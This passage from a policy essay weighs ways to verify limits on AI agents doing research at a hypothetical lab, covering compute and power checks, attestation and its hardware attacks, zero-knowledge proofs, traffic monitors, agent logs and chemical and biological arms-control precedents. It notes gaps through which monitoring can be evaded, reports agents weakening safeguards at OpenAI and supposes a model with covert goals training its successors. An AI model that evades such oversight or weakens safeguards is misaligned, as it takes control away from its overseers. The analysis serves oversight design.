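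Power meters provide another check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Calder's 100,000 chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts. Suppose the jobs in Calder's register should have drawn 85 megawatts on average, but the meter shows 90. The extra 5 megawatts would be enough to run about 5,000 chips.

The weak point is the estimate of how much power the declared jobs should have drawn. If it could be wrong by five megawatts in either direction, the regulator couldn't tell a secret project on those 5,000 chips from an error. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would do about 10²⁵ in 60 days, enough to reach the European threshold for the most capable models. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for declared jobs that ran more slowly than they should have, but they consider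 sensors best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute.

Hidden data centres are even harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot those above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They cite Epoch AI, which tried to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and linked 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, with no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less compute.

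A domestic regulator has some advantages over a treaty inspector. It can require cloud companies to report how many chips they rent to Calder and compare Calder's spending with the chips it declares. A few hundred undeclared chips would still be easy to miss, and Calder's agent needed only 40 small runs to find its new data order. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. These methods are therefore much better suited to enforcing a cap on agents' total compute than a ban on particular experiments. At Calder, that cap would be equivalent to 20,000 chips.

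### Signed statements from secure processors

Remote attestation lets a machine show a distant checker what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads. The checker sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. A valid signature shows that the response is new and came from a genuine chip. The checker then compares the hash with that of the approved software to confirm that they match.

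Many secure processors also keep data encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator can't read it. Together these features could replace the jointly guarded data centre. Calder's own machines would run the regulator's checking program on Calder's secret files, and the regulator would receive a signed result.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe secure processors as fast but reliant on trust in the manufacturer. The processors are already on sale, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

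However, researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections by tampering with the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap physical attack that worked against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) describes another, which also requires control of the server.

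Cloud customers can partly accept this weakness because a cloud provider guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own clients. A regulator, however, would be relying on the chips to expose any violations by Calder, which owns the machines, employs the technicians and can work on the hardware undisturbed for years. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that attestation covers which software is running but not who holds the machine or whether anyone has tampered with it. The regulator would have to establish those facts separately, with seals, cameras and surprise inspections.

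Attestation may not show which machine did the work. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of the Technical University of Dresden. His team found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a client verified a genuine server and then sent its data to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation's signed statement to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

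Designers usually can't fix a flaw in a chip after it is made. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so replacing 100,000 would cost Calder $3 billion. Until the hardware improves, attestation will mainly catch companies that are careless or only want to cut corners. A determined company would have the time and money to copy what the researchers did.

### Proofs that depend on mathematics

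Zero-knowledge proofs were a tool for computation before arms-control researchers adapted them to compare warheads. They don't require anyone to trust a chip. Calder would commit to a model's weights, and a program would turn the calculation into a long list of equations. Calder would then prove that it knew numbers that satisfied all the equations and matched the commitment, without disclosing the numbers.

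The regulator can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Most of the computation in an AI model is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Suppose Calder claims to know the total of about a billion terms. In each round, the regulator sends a random number, and Calder answers with a short formula that reduces the claim to one about a sum half as long. After 30 rounds only one term remains, and the regulator can check it against the commitment. A false total would be extremely unlikely to pass all these random challenges.

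The proof is much harder to produce than to check. In figures Xia and colleagues collected from recent systems, proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) took nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, took two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to cover every intermediate value, and it uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for.

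If the same ratio held for Calder-7, proving the whole run in 60 days would take 100 million chips, about five times as many as Epoch AI counted worldwide. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

An alternative is to prove a fact about the finished model. The company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the company proves what the model scored. Because the weights are fixed first, the company can't train the model to pass those questions. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. A regulator could use this to learn, without receiving the weights, whether Calder-7 had crossed a capability threshold. The result would not show how Calder trained the model or who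 did the research.

Another shortcut is to check a random path through the neural network instead of proving the full computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while the random-path check took a few milliseconds. The check gives a weaker, statistical guarantee and reveals a sample of the model's internal values.

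For a rule on automated research, zero-knowledge proofs may be most useful for simple arithmetic. Calder could commit to its compute ledger and prove that agents' experiments used less than 20% of the total, without disclosing any job or even the exact share. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took 463 seconds on a server to commit to about 268 million numbers and complete a proof about them. A ledger of a million jobs, with a few numbers for each, is dozens of times smaller. The proof would give the regulator the same information as one of the lights on the sealed log-reader, without a box in Calder's building. Like the box, the proof would depend on the ledger being accurate, so the regulator would still need the chip counts and the power readings.

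### Monitors on cables and around chips

A regulator can also watch what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends the regulator only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the regulator receives, so the company can confirm that nothing else gets out. The regulator can later pick some hashes at random, and the company must produce the original data for a secure facility to check.

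The design has no processor that both sides have to trust, so it avoids a problem that troubled the makers of warhead detectors. Nobody has tested a complete device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The monitor's main gap is that a company could hide information in its models' outputs, which vary slightly even when everyone is honest. In the worst case, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. A research result such as Calder's data order takes only about 200 bits, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that no device could stop leaks that small. The monitor could therefore make it harder for Calder to train a secret model and move it elsewhere, but it would do little to reveal a secret experiment.

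Another proposal limits the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside. Such a group could run a finished model for customers but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run, and the inspector wouldn't need to see any code. This would help enforce a ban on training a successor model, but agents could still run small experiments, many of which would fit on 128 chips.

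The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sees everything going in and out. The second processor signs statements about what the chip did. Processors in different enclosures can combine their statements into one showing, for example, that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without disclosing the exact number. Trying to open an enclosure erases its secret signing key and could also destroy the chip.

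This design addresses the main weakness of ordinary attestation, which is that the owner has physical access to the hardware, but only if the enclosure can withstand attacks by a state or a very rich company. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

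A flexHEG can also enforce rules. A government, a group of states or the device's owner could program it to refuse large training runs without a licence, or to stop working if it missed a regular software update. Whoever controlled the rules, including a hacker who stole that control, could then shut down a laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A regulator that only needs evidence could choose a version that measures but can't block anything, because that version would be a less tempting target for hackers.

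### Six layers, and how ready they are

Because each of these tools has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods that fail for different reasons. They identified six layers from interviews with 18 experts and a review of existing research. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could answer all four of their questions, so each extra layer is a backup.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
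|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The company owns the chips and can tamper with them |
| Network taps | Separate devices read a sample of the traffic between chips | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power readings and partial re-runs show whether declared work adds up | Small projects disappear in the margin of error |
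| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Only people who know about a violation can report it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that companies or states could probably get around the first three layers until researchers made substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise found that the vast majority of approaches needed years of work, but argued that physical inspections could often stand in for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 mechanisms as of April 2026. It classed power monitoring, cloud companies' usage records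 and physical inspections as ready to use, and on-chip meters and methods for proving how a company trained a model as still in development.

The last three layers need little new technology, but automation weakens them because they rely on frontier AI involving many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. At Calder, one team leader and two agents found and approved a better training method in three days, so only one person could have told an inspector about it. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still manage companies and maintain data centres. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. That would help only if the agents did so reliably, and OpenAI's agents have already weakened safeguards at their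 own company.

### Who chose the experiment?

Even if all these tools worked perfectly, they would show what the machines did but not who thought of the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues state that their system checks whether a scientist trained a model according to a plan, not how the scientist arrived at the plan. If the regulator repeated one of Calder's 40 small runs, it would get the same weights whether an agent or the team leader had thought of the new data order.

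The agents' own records contain the evidence of authorship, so Calder would have to log and commit those too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and protecting the record from tampering. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a similar system that also covers human approvals and messages between agents. The law doesn't yet require this. Europe's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. The Act's high-risk categories also don't obviously include a laboratory's research agents.

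Frequent commitments would help establish who had an idea first. Suppose Calder files a hash of its agent logs every hour. The agent's proposal, written at 2:14 on Tuesday morning, would be covered by the hash filed at three o'clock. If the team leader later claimed the idea and Calder added an earlier instruction to support the claim, the logs would no longer match the hashes it had already filed. A spoken suggestion wouldn't appear in the logs, so a law could require a person to have written an idea down before the agent did for it to count as theirs.

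Calder could also leave some agents out of the log, for example by running them on an outside company's service. The regulator could look for gaps by comparing the log with the records of the software that assigns processors. Every job should match either an entry in an agent's log or an instruction that a person signed, and inspectors could start with the jobs that match neither.

Approvals also need a separate record. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm one email in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions, which the agent doesn't control, has no permission for that email. The click doesn't count as approval under the firm's policy, so the firm's claim is false.

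A regulator could apply the same test to Calder's rule that a person must approve every change to the next large training run. Each approval would include a hash of the exact change and a particular person's signature, made with a key that agents couldn't use. An agent then couldn't approve its own work, and nobody could reuse a signature for a different change. The regulator would know who approved the new data order, when, and that they had the summary open for ten minutes. But as Zhao says of the email, even complete records wouldn't show what the approver understood.

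## Does the need for secrecy justify weaker detection?

No method of checking Calder's research catches everything, and the regulator could usually find more if it saw more. A government might still choose to see less because it valued the secrets more than the extra certainty. No frontier developer openly argues for weak detection, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published more about automated research this year. But a company that removes evidence from an evaluator's report in effect chooses secrecy over certainty for everyone who reads the report.

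### The case for seeing less

A regulator that learns too little can ask for more later, but it can't undo a leak once a rival has read a training method. A government unsure how much to demand could therefore reasonably start by asking for little. This argument is strongest for model weights and for the rare idea as important as the Transformer, and weaker for most methods, which lose their value within months.

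A leak might also help a less careful developer. Arnold argues that transparency rules can't stop Chinese espionage, and that China developing the most advanced AI first would be at least as dangerous as the risks those rules address. Theft could make the victim less careful too. Suppose Calder is six months ahead of its rivals and plans to spend two of those months testing Calder-7. If a rival steals its methods and catches up, Calder may skip the tests.

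However, Arnold doesn't conclude that governments should see less. For models of intermediate risk, he would combine compulsory transparency and safety tests with state-enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. He wants to stop foreign spies, and this is compatible with giving officials access.

Companies that fear disclosure may also write less down. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had let employees' chat messages delete automatically after 24 hours while Epic Games was suing it, despite a duty to keep them. Calder could tell its agents to stop saving their reasoning. That would deprive the regulator of its best evidence of who had an idea and make it harder for Calder to notice agents misbehaving. A law can reduce this risk by requiring the records and making it a violation to run a job without a log.

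### The case for seeing more

Failing to detect automated research could also do permanent harm. If a model with covert goals had helped train its successors, a regulator that found out a year late might face several generations of affected models. Theft of a six-month lead gives a rival at most 2.4 times the effective compute, and that gain fades, whereas a feedback loop between models and their successors would grow as long as nobody noticed it. People who think such a loop is unlikely will reasonably worry more about theft, so the disagreement is largely about how likely the loop is.

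Toner told the Senate that concerns about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risks. She also pointed out that the secrets on companies' own computers are already exposed to spies. A disclosure should therefore be judged by the risk it adds, which is little for a small filing. She conceded that it would be a mistake to force companies to disclose information that would damage their competitiveness, such as model designs, training recipes and full datasets.

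Companies can also claim secrecy to protect commercial interests unrelated to safety. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that under the EU's AI Act a company can delay a regulator by claiming confidentiality with little evidence, while the regulator has to prove that it strictly needs the material. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim and, if they failed, let the regulator see the material in a secure facility.

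The last argument is that most detection doesn't require the recipes. This is true of compute totals and approval records, but METR's November assessment depended on training data that Anthropic considered too valuable to publish. Both sides are partly guessing how inspections would work, though two arms-control treaties offer some evidence.

### What chemical companies agreed to

Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants as well as weapons sites, because some ingredients of nerve agents also go into ordinary products. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised the US Congress, saw an "unavoidable tradeoff" between gathering enough information and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could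 ease the problem by preparing in advance.

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may take away. They can request only the information they need, and may not record anything unrelated that they see. Plans and photographs needed only for one plant's inspections can be kept locked at that plant. Inspection reports contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see that country's confidential information. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability, so a company that loses a secret can't claim damages from it.

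The most intrusive visit is a challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member country. The site may be a factory or military base with no connection to chemical weapons, so the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host control what inspectors see, under an arrangement called managed access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to showing whether banned substances or their residues are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

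The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it covered is unrelated to a violation. If it covers a reactor, for example, it might offer a sample from the drain.

The chemical test is a working information barrier. Inspectors can set their analyser to a mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so they never learn what else the plant makes.

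The inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter. They watch the exits during the wait, and chemical residues are hard to remove in that time. Files are much easier to change, so a similar delay at Calder would be safe only if the regulator already held hashes of the logs.

### What the inspections found, and what leaked

In recent years the OPCW has planned about 200 industrial inspections a year, down from 241 before the pandemic. American companies have a Commerce Department escort during inspections, according to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, and the department's BIS handbook tells them to identify confidential information before the inspectors arrive. Testimony from Congress's audit office, GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), found that the first seven American companies inspected had generally been able to protect their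 confidential information. That is a small sample, and companies may not know what inspectors remembered.

The known breaches involve politics more than industry. In 2018 the OPCW sent a team to investigate a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), one inspector gave outside professors a USB drive with material from the highest of the organisation's three secrecy levels. He falsely told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and exchanged drafts through his personal email. His unofficial assessment appeared on a website in May 2019, but the investigators couldn't establish who sent it there. A second inspector kept discussing secret material with former colleagues after he left the OPCW.

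Both men had signed secrecy agreements, and neither cooperated with the investigation. The OPCW called the breaches serious and promised more training. The OPCW's account is disputed. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article sympathetic to the inspectors, reports that an international labour tribunal later awarded one of them damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision against him.

Russia, a member state, caused the other known breach. Its agents tried to hack the OPCW's wireless network, and it secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on samples from the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* recounts how foreign minister Sergei Lavrov then quoted the report at a news conference. None of this involved a company's production methods, which is encouraging but inconclusive, because a rival who learned a method from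 an inspector would have good reason to keep quiet.

The treaty has done worse at catching determined violators. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw their removal. Its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. After the Syrian government fell, OPCW (2025) reported that the remaining work would be smaller than the original removal but more complex, partly because of the unprecedented number of sites. Yet through 2025 no country had demanded a challenge inspection. Undeclared sites and political reluctance weakened detection far more than covered equipment did.

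### The biological inspections that never happened

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. From 1995 a group of member states negotiated an inspection protocol. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to some of them at random, and faced investigations if others suspected a violation.

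*Biological Weapons Convention*, which Woollett wrote while working for the American drug makers' association, cites a 1999 bill in Congress which recognised that a single strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment. Losing one during an inspection might cost billions of dollars. A strain is easier to steal than a chemical plant's process because a thief needs only a few living cells.

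On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), the American negotiator's speech announcing the decision, gave the risk to commercial secrets as one of several reasons. It argued that a factory's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its layout could reveal how it worked so efficiently, so covering parts of the factory could not guarantee that visitors would infer nothing. A company that covered too much might also look guilty.

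Mahley's other main argument was that inspections would find very little. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. He said even the most intrusive visits possible "would still not provide useful, accurate, or complete information". If he was right, inspections weren't worth even a small risk to trade secrets.

Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, had answered most of this shortly before the decision. The protocol protected secrets better than the chemical treaty did, because routine visits involved no sampling and declarations contained no confidential information. Drug factories already accepted more intrusive visits from health inspectors. Other countries had reported on 12 trial visits and concluded each time that the visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect their secrets. The United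 States had contributed no official trial reports, though the 1999 bill had proposed trials. In September 2000 Mahley himself had written that the government was confident it could give biological sites the same protection as chemical ones.

Rosenberg also disagreed about what inspections are for. She expected them to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could follow up, not to prove a violation. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought a violator would want to hide in a commercial factory. But if it had to declare the factory and inspectors might visit, it would have to build a secret site, which is harder to supply and riskier to run.

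The 12 trials are better evidence about secrets than about detection, because their hosts were cooperating and had nothing illegal to hide. Rosenberg's most damaging point is that the United States had helped weaken the protocol before calling it too weak. It had insisted on loopholes for biodefence laboratories and opposed declarations from most factories. She accused officials of using industry's objections to hide concerns of their own. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, both for defensive research. This doesn't prove her accusation, but it shows that the government had its own secrets to protect.

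The protocol might have failed anyway. Ward, a former deputy head of the American delegation, blames the negotiators' mandate in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). The talks required consensus, and some participants were suspected of having illegal programmes. Russia wanted agreed quantities of germs below which a site would count as innocent, and Iran and others wanted to dismantle export controls. But Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries involved had supported the text in the two days before Mahley spoke. Both accounts can be true, since a few countries could have blocked the text under a consensus rule.

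The talks collapsed, and *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) notes that few countries had expected the United States to reject the format of the negotiations as well as the text. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington research institute, gathered more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers, who drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. Governments did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022. By August 2026 they had settled nearly all the wording on what those discussions might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The working group had five working days left, in December, to finish its report, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described transfers of biological technology as still deeply contested. The treaty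 still has no inspectors more than fifty years after it opened for signature.

### Which treaty AI research resembles

Mahley explained why the chemical model didn't suit biology. For economic reasons, only a limited number of factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle corrosive, toxic materials. An undeclared factory of that kind is therefore suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. Ward adds that equipment in a single room could make enough germs for a devastating attack.

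A large training run is more like the chemical case. It needs tens of thousands of chips and about as much electricity as a small city, and only a handful of companies can afford one. By comparison, the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that Britain collects information from about 350 organisations a year. Calder's 40 small experiments are more like biology, since they could run in a small part of almost any data centre and look like ordinary work.

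The chemical treaty therefore supports inspections to check compliance with a cap on agents' compute or a ban on training a successor model. Mahley's objection has more force against a rule on who comes up with small experiments. Even there, Calder differs from a germ laboratory because its agents write down what they are doing and why, so an inspector who finds a suspicious experiment can often discover its purpose.

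### Five approaches compared

The table sets out what each approach would miss and expose at a company like Calder.

| Approach | What a violator could still hide | What a leak would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Anything it omits or misstates, unless someone checks the records | Whatever the filing contains, which today is very little | In use in California and the EU |
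| Clean-room review | Files it withholds, forged records and spoken ideas | Short findings, and whatever reviewers remember | In use on terms the companies accept, but with few qualified reviewers |
| Classified handling | As much as under the filing or review it protects | The same material, though theft is less likely | The system exists, but clearances are slow and it doesn't cover a company's own records |
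| Information barrier | Forged or missing logs, and work that fits an outdated definition | A few bits a year | Prototypes for warheads and a working version for chemicals, but none for AI logs |
| Attestation and cryptographic proof | Undeclared chips, tampered hardware and the source of an idea | Mostly hashes and signatures | Hashes are ready, but chips that resist their owners are not |

Unlike the other options, classified handling protects information without detecting anything. The information barrier and attestation expose the least information, but they are the least ready, and both can miss work that never entered the records. Of the options available now, only clean-room review could reveal what a project was for. A government that ruled it out to protect secrets would have weak detection for several years, however much it spent on the alternatives.

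The regulator could combine chip counts, a filing of totals, hashed logs and occasional reading on Calder's premises without ever holding a copy of the data order.

### When the inspector is the rival

A domestic regulator doesn't compete with Calder. Calder's secrets could still leak if someone stole them from the regulator or an official changed jobs, but Calder could sue or press for better security. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated research, however, each would have to assume that the other's inspectors reported everything they saw to laboratories in their own country.

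As an invented example, suppose Calder has a 5% chance of breaking the law in a given year, and reading the 24 project files flagged by a test of its logs raises the chance of catching a violation from 20% to 80%. In 3% of years (0.05 × 0.6), reading the files would then catch a violation that would otherwise go undetected. Assume, as before, that those files hold about a fifth of the value of Calder's methods. If a domestic regulator keeps copies with a 5% yearly risk of theft, and Calder is otherwise secure, the copies add an average yearly loss of about 0.9% of the value of all the methods. Reading the files is worthwhile if an undetected violation would do at least 0.3 times as much harm as losing all the methods (0.9 ÷ 3).

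The table repeats this for other kinds of access. It assumes they all catch violations equally well, which overrates the lights, since they depend on unfalsified logs.

| What the inspector gets | Domestic regulator with a 5% yearly risk of theft | Rival state that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 project files | 1.6 times | 32 times |
| The 24 flagged files | 0.3 times | 6 times |
| Two red or green lights a quarter | Almost zero | Almost zero |

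Showing a file to a rival's inspector therefore needs a justification about twenty times as strong as showing it to a domestic inspector. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which would favour inspection in both cases. It also treats a stolen method as equally harmful whoever gets it, although a rival state with large data centres could do the most with it.

The leading country has the most to lose from mutual inspection. Mahley made this point about biodefence, where the American programme was the largest that any participant had described. A country that fears inspection can also weaken it for everyone. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress barred inspectors' samples from leaving the country for analysis and let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other members, including any that are hiding violations, can claim the same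 exemptions.

An international body like the OPCW could act as an intermediary between the two governments, though Russia's attempt to hack the OPCW shows that a member may attack the inspectorate. It would be safer to choose rules that inspectors can check without reading research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. A rival would learn the size of the data centres, which satellites can already estimate, but nothing about training methods. Two states could probably verify a limit on large training runs this way, but a ban on AI agents designing experiments would be much harder to check.

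### Where the secrecy argument holds

If a regulator enforcing a rule on automated research asked for a copy of Calder's model weights, Calder would be right to refuse, because weights don't show whether a person or an agent had the ideas. It would also be right to refuse a permanent live connection to its agent logs, because filing hashes of the logs every hour would protect the record almost as well. And it has good reason to keep its code from any inspector who answers to a rival state. In each case, the extra access would expose Calder's secrets much more than it would improve detection.

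The need for secrecy does not justify weaker detection when it protects facts, such as how many seconds a person spends approving a change, that would mainly embarrass the company. The same is true of totals, which help a rival only a little, and of methods old enough that rivals have probably caught up. The secrecy argument is also suspect when a company demands the sole right to judge its own claims, or weakens a check and then dismisses it as useless.

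The entry from 2:14 on Tuesday morning is the hardest case because it both proves that an agent had the idea and reveals the idea. The chemical treaty's rule on covered equipment suggests an answer. Calder could withhold the entry from a filing, but it would have to show some other way that an agent had the idea, for example by letting a reviewer without ties to a competitor read the entry on Calder's premises. If Calder rejected every alternative, the regulator could count the project's compute towards the agents' 20% cap. Calder would then have a reason to claim secrecy only where a leak would hurt it more than losing that room under the cap.

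A duty to report progress can work despite larger gaps in detection than a ban on AI systems building their successors can, because a single hidden project could defeat the ban. A legislature that wants such a ban but won't let anyone read the relevant files would do better to write a rule that inspectors can check by monitoring chips and electricity use.
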